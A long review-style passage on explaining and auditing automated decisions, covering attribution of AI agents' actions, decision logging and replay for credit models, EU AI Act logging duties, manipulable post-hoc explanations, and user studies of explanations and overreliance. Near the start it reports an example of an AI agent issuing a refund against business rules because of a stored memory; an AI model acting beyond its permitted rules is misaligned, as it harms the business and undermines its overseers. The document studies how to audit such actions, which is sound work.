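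*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) argues for asking separately which policy was behind an agent's action and where details such as a reservation number came from, because a method that only ranks everything important to the action will mix the two. The policy question is about authority, which Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide into the data an agent may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. For example, an agent might be allowed to look up reservations but not to cancel them.

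*Agent libOS* (2026) describes software that records the links from a model's output to the tool, the permission and any human decision involved. The paper sensibly does not claim that these links show what caused the action, since a permission to cancel reservations was probably also in place during thousands of conversations in which the agent canceled nothing.

*LMLineage* (2026) looks for the sources of each sentence an agent writes by finding the passages closest in meaning among everything the agent received. This takes seconds and doesn't require running the model again. But similarity is weak evidence of influence, because two documents may contain the same rule, and an instruction such as "never offer a refund" may change what an agent does without resembling anything it writes.

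*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issued a refund against normal business rules because it had stored a memory of positive feedback for an earlier refund. The paper's method scores how much each memory, tool result and thought contributed to the action, then scores individual sentences in the same way. An investigator who suspects one item can also remove it and run the agent again, using simulated tools so that the rerun doesn't repeat real actions such as cancelling a reservation. If either of two instructions would have been enough to cause the action, removing only one changes nothing, so both will look irrelevant unless the investigator also removes them together.

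Long-running agents make this even harder, because they summarize what they read and store the summary for later. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, describes reliably tracing a source through paraphrases, summaries, memory and messages between agents as an open problem. If an agent read a complaint in March and saved only the note "this customer should get refunds", deleting the complaint before a rerun in June wouldn't change the refund, because the note would still be there. To test the complaint's influence, the investigator would have to rerun the agent from March without the complaint and let it write its notes again.

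## Keeping records so that a decision can be explained later

An investigator can rerun an agent from March only if someone kept its inputs and memory from that time. The same is true of a credit model and its inputs. Doshi-Velez and colleagues contrast this with doctors, who can usually explain a diagnosis later even without the notes that many clinics require. Some designers have AI systems delete data to save space or protect privacy.

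An AI system has some advantages over a doctor when a decision must be explained later. The doctor's memory may be wrong, and a lawsuit gives her a motive to remember events in her own favor. Unlike a doctor's decision, a loan model's decision can be rerun, because the stored application is the same a year later and an expert can run the model on it again.

But the stored data have to include the factors people will later ask about. If a lender never recorded applicants' ages, an expert can't work out which of the model's inputs stand in for age. Doshi-Velez and her coauthors suggest that the two sides could then agree on a substitute measure. They also point out that courts can already deal with missing records, for example by drawing inferences against the party that could have supplied them.

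### What the record has to contain

Companies that use AI often keep logs that don't record enough to reconstruct a decision. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) reports that business software often logs an AI service's inputs and outputs but leaves out the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, the configuration, and the thresholds and later processing that shaped the result.

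Suppose the bank stored only the applicant's data and her risk score of 0.62, and has since raised its cutoff from 0.5 to 0.65. Its current settings would approve her, and nothing in the log would show why it refused her in March. A fuller record would contain the following:

| Item | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, as the model received them | Income, debts, missed payments | Nobody can tell whether the data were wrong |
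| Model version | The exact model in use that day | The bank explains a different model's decision |
| Settings | The 0.5 cutoff; a language model's instructions | The same score leads to a different decision |
| Random draws | The seed, a number that fixes the software's random choices | A rerun differs by luck |
| Retrieved documents | The lending policy as it read that day | A rerun uses a later edition |
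| Output | The score, the decision and any written reasoning | An examiner has nothing to compare the rerun with |
| Human action | Who accepted or overrode the score, and when | The bank blames the model for a person's decision |

Even the version of the model that ran can be hard to identify. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a log for agents that write software, with separate fields for the model the user requested and the model that ran. In their example, the user requests a model by its general name and gets a version dated July 1, 2026. Their format also names an accountable owner, and software signs each finished record so that later edits can be detected.

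As they acknowledge, a valid signature shows only that the record hasn't changed since the signing. The record may still have been false or incomplete from the start, and a signature doesn't stop anyone from deleting it. (Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells the kind of registry that would hold these records, and they describe the design without reporting any use of it.)

Records of a decision are often weakest on what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight, which logs of a system's inputs and outputs don't capture. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies offer an organizational chart as proof of human oversight. Better proof would name the reviewer and show what she was authorized to decide and when she had to step in. It would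 also help to know how long the bank's clerk spent on the application. If she approved every score within two seconds, she probably wasn't reviewing them.

### Replaying and probing a disputed decision

Suppose the applicant disputes her refusal in June. With a full record, an examiner could do the following:

1. Restore the March model and its settings, and run it on the stored application.
2. Check that the score is 0.62 again. If it isn't, the record is incomplete or someone has altered it, and the examiner shouldn't trust explanations based on the rerun.
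3. Compare the stored data with the facts. The record may show two missed payments where her bank statements show one.
4. Change one input at a time and see whether the decision changes. The examiner should try the corrected values, and also characteristics the bank isn't allowed to use, such as race.
5. Find out what the clerk did with the score.

Testing how a change affects a decision is straightforward for a credit model that always gives the same score for the same data. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the examiner also has to determine whether a different result came from the change or from chance.

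Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, uses a small artificial example to show why the random draws matter. An agent takes four steps, each of which comes out as 0 or 1. Steps 1 and 3 have no effect on the result. Step 2 retrieves a document. Step 4 acts on the document, following it 90% of the time and doing the opposite otherwise. The result is

$$y = 0.5\,a_2 + 0.5\,a_4$$

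where $a_2$ and $a_4$ are the outcomes of steps 2 and 4. In the disputed run both were 1, so *y* = 1.

To measure how much a step mattered, the examiner redoes it with a new random choice and reruns the later steps. If the later steps also make new random choices, redoing the irrelevant step 1 lowers the average result to 0.5, because the agent repeats the retrieval too. Redoing the retrieval itself also lowers the average to 0.5, so the irrelevant step looks as important as the decisive one. If the examiner instead reuses the recorded random draws for the later steps, the measured effect is correctly 0 for step 1 and −0.5 for the retrieval.

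An effect of zero doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant. In about one run in ten, step 4 does the opposite of what the document says. The two halves of the formula then cancel, so the retrieval has an effect of exactly 0 even though it contributed to the result. In Mahale's example this happens only when the two weights are equal, but someone examining a real agent wouldn't know the weights.

A stored seed may not be enough for an exact replay, because a model's output can also depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. A bank that rents its model cannot control that. The examiner can still run the model many times with and without a change and compare the refusal rates. This shows whether the change makes a refusal more likely, but not whether it would have reversed the original decision.

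### What it costs to record everything

Suppose a lender makes 1,000,000 decisions, recording a decision costs 0.01, explaining one costs 2, and 1% of applicants ask for an explanation (these numbers are invented).

- Explaining every decision costs 1,000,000 × 2 = 2,000,000.
- Recording every decision and explaining on request costs 1,000,000 × 0.01 + 10,000 × 2 = 30,000.

The difference is so large that the exact figures hardly matter. If each later explanation cost 20 instead of 2, because someone had to restore an old model, the total for recording would still be only 210,000.

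This comparison leaves out the people who never ask because they can't tell there was an error. An applicant whom the lender confused with someone of the same name may assume that her income was too low. Part of the 1,970,000 that the lender saves therefore comes from leaving such mistakes uncorrected.

Records can help these people too, if somebody uses the records. Suppose one applicant complains, and an examiner finds that the software read blank income fields as zero. The lender can then search its records for every other refusal with a blank income field and reconsider them. If it had sent a million explanations and kept no records, it would have to wait for each person to notice the error. For another 20,000, it could examine a random 1% of all decisions to estimate how many mistakes it is missing and whom they affect. A lender that doesn't want to reopen old refusals may do neither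 unless a regulator requires it to.

### Crash recorders and the "ethical black box"

Vehicles have carried data recorders for decades. A flight data recorder keeps roughly the last 25 hours of flight and overwrites anything older. The event data recorder in a car saves a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed and braking. These devices record what the vehicle did, so an ordinary car recorder could show that a self-driving car didn't brake for a pedestrian, but not whether the software failed to detect her or detected her and predicted that she would stop.

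In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. They argued that without one, investigators could not discover why a robot caused an accident and nobody could establish responsibility.

A vehicle's recorder can store detailed data because it soon overwrites most of it and saves the rest only when there is a crash. A wrongful loan refusal can't trigger saving in the same way, because the bank's software can't distinguish it from a rightful one, and the complaint may arrive a year later. Lenders therefore need to keep a smaller record of every decision for much longer. Saving data only after a crash can also miss evidence in vehicle cases. If a self-driving car brakes for no reason and the two cars behind it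 hit each other, the self-driving car's recorder may save nothing.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include most credit scoring, to log events automatically over their lifetime (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and major modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after selling it, and to the user's monitoring of how it operates. The article doesn't list explaining a decision to the person it affects as a purpose of the logs.

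Article 12 specifies what logs must contain at a minimum only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For credit scoring, the law requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which is open to wide interpretation.

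*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can technically meet the record-keeping duty and still lack the information a human overseer needs to answer the question she faces. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that regulators and standards bodies are converging on a more demanding baseline. Under that baseline, logs must reveal tampering, which Article 12 doesn't mention, and be complete enough to reconstruct a system's chain of decisions.

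The Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months. Article 19, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies this minimum to providers, and Article 26 applies it to organizations that use the systems, according to the European Commission's page on that article. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and banks must keep the logs with the documents they already keep under financial law. For other companies, six months could easily be too short. Someone who asks in October about a decision from March may find that the log is gone, though the provider must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

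The timetable also leaves a sixteen-month gap in which people can request explanations under the Act, but it doesn't yet oblige anyone to keep the evidence. Mahale points out that the right to an explanation has applied since August 2, 2026, but that the EU postponed the logging duty for systems such as credit scoring to December 2, 2027.

### When someone has to delete the data

Decision records contain personal data, so a leak does more damage the longer the bank has been collecting them. EU data protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. The AI Act doesn't specify how long the data is needed. Its six-month minimum for keeping records applies unless other law provides otherwise, and both articles mention data protection law in particular.

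The applicant can decide for herself whether to have her evidence deleted, provided the bank tells her what she would lose. The question is harder when the evidence concerns other people. Explaining the decision with Shapley values requires a set of applicants to compare her with, and explaining why the model weighs debt so heavily may require its training data. If people in either dataset have their data deleted, the bank may no longer be able to explain why it refused her.

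Checking for discrimination requires collecting more personal data. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that the law must let designers collect data on protected characteristics, because otherwise nobody can test whether a model uses other data as substitutes for them. They would allow designers to use the protected data only for such checks, so that a clerk handling a case never sees them.

The bank could partly solve this by giving the applicant a signed copy of her record with the refusal. It could later delete its own copy and keep only a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The digest can't restore the file, but it would prove that her copy is genuine, and an examiner could run the archived model on that copy. However, the bank could no longer search old decisions for others affected by the same fault. For loans, that seems too great a loss in the first year or two,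 while complaints are still likely.

### When the evidence is at another company

Jankov and Piernot describe AI-assisted decisions as the product of a chain that can include the company using the system, its software supplier, a cloud provider and the developer of the underlying model. The organization that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. Providers also update and replace the models they host, so a system that a bank tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that agents make decisions even harder to explain, because the evidence may be spread across several of them and no single log contains the whole decision.

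The AI Act doesn't fully solve this, since Articles 19 and 26 cover only the logs under a company's own control. The bank could keep the applications and its supplier could keep the model's outputs, and both would comply even if no shared reference number connected the two sets of records.

Before it refuses anyone, the bank therefore needs a contract that gives it shared reference numbers, notice of model changes, and the right to rerun old versions for as long as applicants can complain. A small bank may not be able to get these terms from a large AI company, but it could instead use a model that it can download and archive. If it does neither and can't explain a refusal, it is fairest for the bank, not the applicant, to bear the loss, because the bank chose the supplier.

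### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

A bank with a complete record can still choose which explanation to give. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, the maker of a skin cancer detection tool wants the doctors who use it to understand it. In an adversarial setting, such as a dispute over a bank's refusal, the bank wants its decision to stand and has no incentive to give an explanation that would help the applicant.

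They argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. Every post hoc explanation therefore depends on choices, and in a dispute the bank makes them:

- It chooses the explanation method and its settings. When Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same model and person, they got four markedly different rankings of what mattered.
- It chooses the model. Two models that agreed on 94% of cases could give quite different explanations for a case on which they agreed.
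- It chooses the people with whom the method compares the applicant, which can change which feature looks like the main reason, as happened with her Shapley values.

Counterfactuals leave a bank even more freedom to choose its explanation. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, a common type of opaque model had more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. Each one correctly describes a change that would have led to approval, so if one would embarrass the bank, the bank can send another without lying.

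A reader also can't rely on an explanation to look wrong when the model is bad. Bordt and colleagues trained one tumor classifier properly, to 96% accuracy, and another of the same kind on random labels. The Shapley-value explanations of the two were hard to tell apart.

They conclude that an examiner should query the system directly. Even to check that the explanations match the model, she has to be able to submit cases and see the decisions. She can then test for discrimination on cases of her own choosing and ignore the bank's explanations. This is convincing as long as she is querying the right model. If the bank has replaced the March model, or shows her a less discriminatory one, she will be testing a model that didn't make the decisions under review. She should first run the model on stored applications and check that it reproduces the decisions the bank made at the time.

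One reply is that explanations can make an examiner's work much faster. To check whether the bank's scorecard uses postcodes, she could submit pairs of applications that differ only in postcode and look for a pair with different decisions. If 1% of pairs would get different decisions, she needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) prove in *XAudit* that a single counterfactual explanation is enough for a model that adds up weighted features.

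The proof uses the fact that the nearest approved application, measured in a straight line, always lies in the direction of the weights. For the applicant with an income of 3 and two missed payments, it has an income of 3.1 and 1.7 missed payments. The changes, +0.1 and −0.3, are in the same ratio as the scorecard's weights, 0.5 and −1.5. Every feature that the model uses has to change a little, so if the postcode stays the same, the model ignores it. (This doesn't work with distance measures that favor changing only a few features.)

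But the proof assumes that the bank answers truthfully, which an examiner in a dispute can't take for granted. The method also saves her little time, because a computer can submit 300 pairs very quickly. It would be more useful if each query took longer, for example because a person had to fill in every application by hand.

A better reply is that regulators, not the bank, could choose the method, its settings and the comparison group before any dispute begins. Such a rule could prevent a bank from picking whichever explanation suits it, even though, as Bordt and colleagues would point out, no method is the correct one. Accounting rules are partly arbitrary too, and they still make it harder to hide a loss. The bank would still choose its model, so this would reduce the problem without eliminating it.

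The argument also applies much less to built-in explanations. Bordt and colleagues expect understandable models to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial settings.

Outsiders can do very little to check explanations without access to the model. Suppose a consumer group collects the explanations that thousands of applicants received and compares them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that this can require an enormous number of cases, because each explanation holds only for people very similar to the one who received it. For example, if an explanation covers half the range of each of 20 independent features, it applies to only about one applicant in a million ($0.5^{20}$). The group would need about a million explanations to expect even one from another person it applies to. The paper concludes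 that only an auditor with more access to the model can check the explanations.

### Whether an explanation can reveal a wrong decision

Even an honest explanation may not help the applicant prove that the bank was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) show in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanations reveal at most an error somewhere among cases like hers. Suppose the bank tells her that it would have approved her if she earned $100 more a year. She may argue that two people so alike should get the same decision. If she is right, the model misjudges one of them, but the mistake could be approving the other person rather than refusing her.

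Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a decision by the bank's own standards.

If the applicant can prove that she missed one payment, not two, and the model approves her with the corrected figure, the bank has to reverse the refusal or question its own model. She often can't see such errors in the data, because she knows only what she entered herself, not what the bank took from other databases.

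*Disagreement between equally good models.* Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, and different choices could have produced equally accurate models. Suppose that 30 of 100 such models would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a model picked at random from this set has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her, if her data are correct. This isn't the chance that her refusal was wrong, because whether refusal is the right decision doesn't depend on how many models disagree. But her result did depend partly on luck, which is a good reason for a person to look at her case.

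If software flags a student for cheating, she can show the school handwritten notes and early drafts that the software did not analyze. The flag may have been reasonable given the data the software had, but the school should decide on all the evidence.

Which records the bank needs depends on the kind of evidence. To deal with wrong data, it needs the stored application and the old model. To find out how other models would have decided, it needs the training data and a description of how it chose its model. New evidence comes from the applicant, so the bank only has to let her submit it.

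Explanations still help people see where to look here. If the bank names missed payments as the main reason and the applicant has never missed one, she knows at once what to dispute. She could find the same error by reading all the data the bank used, and if there were only 20 entries, that would be more reliable. With thousands of entries, she would need an explanation to know which to check first.

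Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, likewise find counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. They propose letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model a limited number of times, and Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar proposal. A dozen queries would be plenty for an applicant to see whether a corrected figure changes the decision, but finding a bias that shows up in one pair of applications in a hundred would take far more, so an examiner with full access would still have to look for it.

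## Explanations on request and their effect on trust and reliance

Experiments on explanations on request have mostly studied people who make a decision with an AI system's advice, such as a bank clerk who can read an explanation while she is still free to overrule the model. They have less often studied people who read an explanation after the decision, such as an applicant contesting the bank's refusal.

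Making her ask could improve her decisions in two ways. First, if she studies the application before seeing the model's advice, she forms an opinion that she can compare with it. If she sees the advice first, her own judgment may stay close to it. Second, she would have fewer explanations to read and might read them more carefully. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely make the effort to evaluate each explanation and instead form a general impression of the system's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve.

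The drawback of giving explanations on request is that clerks will mostly ask when they have doubts. A clerk who feels sure about a wrong recommendation would benefit most from an explanation but has no reason to ask for one. Others may not ask because they are in a hurry or suspect they won't like the answer.

### More trust and better-placed trust

Trust is an attitude toward a system, while reliance is what a person does with its advice. Overreliance means following the advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. An explanation that makes a user more willing to follow every recommendation increases their trust, but that trust is better placed only if they also get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

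Suppose the model is right about a share *p* of applications, and the clerk follows a share *a* of its right recommendations and a share *b* of its wrong ones. She can only approve or refuse, so whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation she makes the right decision:

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

The table below uses *p* = 0.9 and invented values for the rest. It compares an explanation that only persuades her with one that helps her notice mistakes.

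| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy | Model's mistakes caught, of 10 in 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 60% | 76% | 4 |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 70% | 84% | 3 |
| Revealing explanation | 80% | 20% | 80% | 8 |

The persuasive explanation makes her more accurate because the model is usually right, but she catches fewer of its mistakes. A bank that looked only at accuracy would choose this explanation over the revealing one, but would do better still using the model alone, which is right 90% of the time. If her job is to catch the model's mistakes, the revealing explanation is much better. Experiments therefore need to report both rates. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly calls for measuring performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust.

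Researchers who only ask people how much they trust a system can't tell the two effects apart. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker*, Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) showed 750 healthy people a video of a chatbot diagnosing either a migraine or temporal arteritis, a much rarer disease that also causes head pain. Depending on the version they watched, viewers saw the chatbot name the symptoms that had influenced it most, cite 8,217 people with the same symptoms and diagnosis, say which other diagnosis it would have suggested if one or two symptoms had been absent, or give no explanation. Everyone then answered questions, including whether they would follow the advice.

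The kind of explanation made no statistically significant difference to trust for either disease (*P* = 0.65 for migraine and 0.09 for temporal arteritis). Woodcock and her coauthors conclude that explanations matter more when people know little about a disease, but a *P* of 0.09 is weak evidence for that. Trust did vary with the disease, but it varied even among people who saw no explanation, so the explanations can't have been the whole cause. A doctor had checked that the diagnoses were sound, so participants had no bad advice to reject, and even a large rise in trust wouldn't have shown that their trust was better placed.

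The basis of trust also matters. The organizational psychologists Roy Lewicki and Barbara Bunker distinguished knowledge-based trust, which comes from knowing someone well enough to predict what they will do, from identification-based trust, which comes from sharing their aims. A clerk can develop knowledge-based trust in a model by watching it succeed and fail. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, cite an experiment in which people adjusted their reliance to a program's accuracy without being told what it was. In another, people relied on a program more after hearing that it was very accurate, though its real accuracy hadn't changed.

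Identification-based trust is a poor reason to rely on an AI system, because the organization behind it may want something different from the user. Woodcock and colleagues point out that symptom checkers are meant to relieve health services by getting people to follow their advice, whereas users want to know what is wrong with them. A friendly explanation from a bank could likewise make an applicant feel that the bank is on her side, but an explanation that lets her check the bank's figures would serve her better.

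### When people have to ask for the advice too

Buçinca and colleagues measured what people did with advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI picked out the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion appeared at once, with an explanation that gave the estimated carbohydrate reduction and the similarity in flavor. Three other designs were meant to make people think first:

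- Participants had to click a button to see the suggestion and the explanation.
- They had to make their own decision first, and could change it after seeing both.
- They had to wait 30 seconds before both appeared.

The table gives the share of questions on which people chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
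| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| The three designs that delay them | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, designs that delayed its help more than tripled the share of right answers and cut overreliance from 64% to 48%. People without any AI still did far better on those questions. Across all questions, delaying the help made no difference.

In the on-request design tested by Buçinca and colleagues, the button hid the AI's suggestion along with the explanation. Participants who didn't click had no advice to rely on, so the experiment can't separate the effect of requesting an explanation from the effect of working without advice, though it is often taken as evidence for explanations on request. The paper also gives results only for its three designs combined. It reports no significant differences among them, but each participant answered only three questions per design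 on which the AI was wrong, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

In the experiment, people who said they trusted the AI more also followed its wrong suggestions more often when choosing what to remove, but they didn't follow its right suggestions significantly more often.

Buçinca and her coauthors also worry that delaying designs mainly help people who already have an advantage. They divided participants by "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys mental effort. Overreliance fell from 77% to 57% in the half who enjoyed it more, and from 50% to 37% in the other half, where the drop was not statistically significant. These results are a reason to look into the problem, but they don't establish that the two drops differ just because only one was significant.

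### Asking for a verdict and asking for a rating

Kokje and colleagues separated requests for advice from requests for information about that advice. Participants looked at pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same man. They received advice from a face-recognition model that was 92.5% accurate on these pairs, and they never found out whether their own answers were correct.

In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs each. For half of the pairs, the model's verdict ("match" or "mismatch") was shown from the start. For the other half, participants had to press a key to see it, which they did in 26.5% of trials. They were about as accurate either way. They followed the verdict more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared by default. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the model's mistakes but made some of their own that the verdict would have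 prevented.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict and could ask only for a similarity rating, a percentage based on how far apart the model placed the two faces. Anything above 60% counted as a match. People asked for the rating in 12.6% of trials. Overall accuracy again didn't differ from when the rating was shown by default, but this time people followed the verdict less often when they had asked for the rating. Kokje and her coauthors infer that people ask for a verdict when they are undecided and for a rating when they already doubt the verdict.

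If that is right, the request may have been a sign of doubt and had little effect of its own. The researchers controlled whether participants had to ask, but participants chose when to ask. Someone who pressed the key because the verdict looked wrong might have rejected it even without seeing the rating. According to the paper's abstract, requested ratings reduced overreliance, yet people who asked about a wrong verdict were not significantly more accurate than those who didn't. There were also few such requests. Participants in the on-request condition saw about six wrong verdicts each, or about 462 in all, and asked for the rating on about 92 of them.

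The request rates show how well people's doubts match the model's mistakes. Participants asked for the rating in 19.9% of trials with a wrong verdict and 12.0% of trials with a right one. Their doubts were therefore somewhat informative, but they let four out of five wrong verdicts pass without asking. And because wrong verdicts were rare, most requests concerned right ones:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{asked}) = \frac{0.075 \times 0.199}{0.075 \times 0.199 + 0.925 \times 0.120} \approx 0.12$$

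The model was right in 88% of the cases where people asked for an explanation, so a good explanation would have to reassure people much more often than it warned them. The similarity rating evidently didn't do this, because people judged the model's correct verdicts less accurately when they had asked for the rating than when they hadn't.

A similarity rating explains little, however, because "25% similar" doesn't show which features differ or why the difference matters. Kokje and colleagues report that Papenkordt (2024), who used explanations in words as well as a certainty figure in an object-classification task, found the opposite, that people who requested explanations followed the advice more. They rejected correct advice less often but followed wrong advice just as often. Neither result supports a general claim that requested explanations increase or reduce trust.

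### Asking only when the person and the model disagree

In a third experiment by Kokje and colleagues, the 86 participants made their own decision first, and the model's verdict appeared automatically, but only if it contradicted theirs. This resembles an explanation triggered by disagreement, although participants saw only the verdict.

People were more accurate with this arrangement than without any advice, but not significantly more accurate than when the verdict was always visible. They kept a right answer 84% of the time when the model's verdict contradicted it, but gave up a wrong answer only 59% of the time when the verdict was correct.

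The trigger also missed every mistake that the person and the model both made. In 1.92% of all trials, the participant's first answer matched a wrong verdict, so nothing appeared and the mistake stood. In another 0.9%, the participant changed their answer to match a wrong verdict. These errors total 2.82% of trials, compared with 2.12% when the verdict was always visible. A bank that explained scores only when its clerk disagreed with the model would have the same problem, because nobody would look into a case where both treated a gap in employment as a bad sign.

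Deciding first doesn't always protect people from bad advice. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. They gave way to wrong suggestions about as often as to right ones. When the suggestion was wrong, they changed 94 of their 203 initial right answers to wrong ones (46%). When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 initial wrong answers (42%).

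The tasks differ most obviously in familiarity, since nearly everyone has a lifetime of practice with faces, while few people know much about managing diabetes. If that difference matters, a design that makes people think first will work best where they have some basis for disagreeing with the AI. In the last step, participants also saw an explanation or some other aid, but the paper is inconsistent about which aids improved accuracy. They were text explanations according to its summary, but visual ones according to its results.

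### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared four kinds of explanation on request, using data about job applicants. The first described how the model reached its decision in the case at hand, and the second gave statistics about its training data. The third combined the reasons for the decision with an account of the model's overall behavior, and the fourth combined information about the model with information about its data. They found no significant differences in accuracy or overreliance among the four kinds.

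Because all four were on request, this comparison can't show whether people should have to ask, but it suggests that the type of explanation may not matter much. People who asked for help were also less confident. Cau and Spano think this could be because seeking support undermines self-confidence, but it seems at least as likely that people asked because they were already unsure, as Kokje and colleagues suppose.

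Another option is to give people part of an explanation and let them work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations led to less overreliance than full ones. A partial explanation has an advantage over a button for requesting one, because even people who feel sure of the answer see that there is something left to check.

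How much work it takes to check an AI's answer may matter more than who starts the check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help. A hard maze takes a long time to solve, but if the explanation draws the AI's route, anyone can see whether it goes through a wall. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI for hard mazes, where they saved people a lot of work, but not for easy ones, which people could solve about as quickly by themselves.

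This would account for several of the disappointing results. Nobody can check a similarity rating by looking at it, and the clerk can't check a Shapley value of −2.25 either. But she can check "two missed payments, in January and April" against the applicant's bank statements in a minute. If the bank wants her to catch mistakes, it should choose explanations she can test against something she already has.

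People seem to want material of this kind. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess a language model's verdicts on eight factual claims. Participants could use each verdict or decide that the claim needed more research. Everyone saw the verdict and how certain the model was. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty. Everyone could click to read the two documents behind the verdict, so the evidence was available on request, rather than the explanations.

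Participants accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation changed this significantly. Most participants (64%) opened both evidence documents for every claim, whereas only 10–28% of people in earlier studies clicked on links to sources. Warren and colleagues suggest this is partly because their documents opened on the same page. Their participants also had up to five minutes per claim and little else to do.

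The explanations reduced the share of participants who opened all the evidence from 83% to 55–57%. This did no measurable harm in the experiment. But people who trusted the model more also used the evidence less (correlation −0.29), so those most inclined to accept a wrong verdict were somewhat less likely to check it.

### People who would rather not know

A clerk may also avoid an explanation because of what she might learn from it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk predictions, but only about 45% chose an explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

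According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the study, some participants got a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others got $1.00 that depended on repayment. The second group was more likely to look at the prediction. They were also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, particularly when they knew it might reveal the influence of race and gender. This difference almost disappeared when the experimenters hid the borrowers' demographic details, so participants weren't simply trying to save time.

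Participants stood to lose money by looking at the explanations. When explanations revealed that the AI had marked borrowers down for being female or non-white, participants more often overrode its profitable recommendation. Those who never saw the explanation could take the profit with a clearer conscience. But when observers could fine participants who had followed biased recommendations, they fined those who had chosen not to see the explanation 51% more.

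This is the strongest evidence against leaving explanations to the clerk's discretion. Banks want their loans repaid and may reward clerks for repayment, the same incentive that led people to avoid explanations. If a bank wants its clerks to notice discrimination, the screen should show the relevant factors whether or not anyone asks.

People can also misjudge an explanation's value when they have nothing to hide. In another of Chan's experiments, an AI had labeled a loan "high risk", possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they could disregard the label if the gap was the reason for it. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. When Chan guided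 them through the reasoning, it rose by 23.7%.

Knowing more about an applicant may therefore lead a clerk to ask for fewer explanations when they would be most useful. People also want explanations for reasons that have little to do with better decisions. Chan (2025) listed curiosity and a sense of control in the plan for this experiment, *Value of AI Explanations*.

### What affected people want

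Willingness to pay is an even worse measure for the people subject to a decision. *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) reports that applicants strongly wanted explanations, but 44% would pay nothing for one. The researchers attribute this partly to disgust at putting a price on something an employer owes them. If the bank charged for explanations and few applicants bought them, it couldn't conclude that the rest didn't care.

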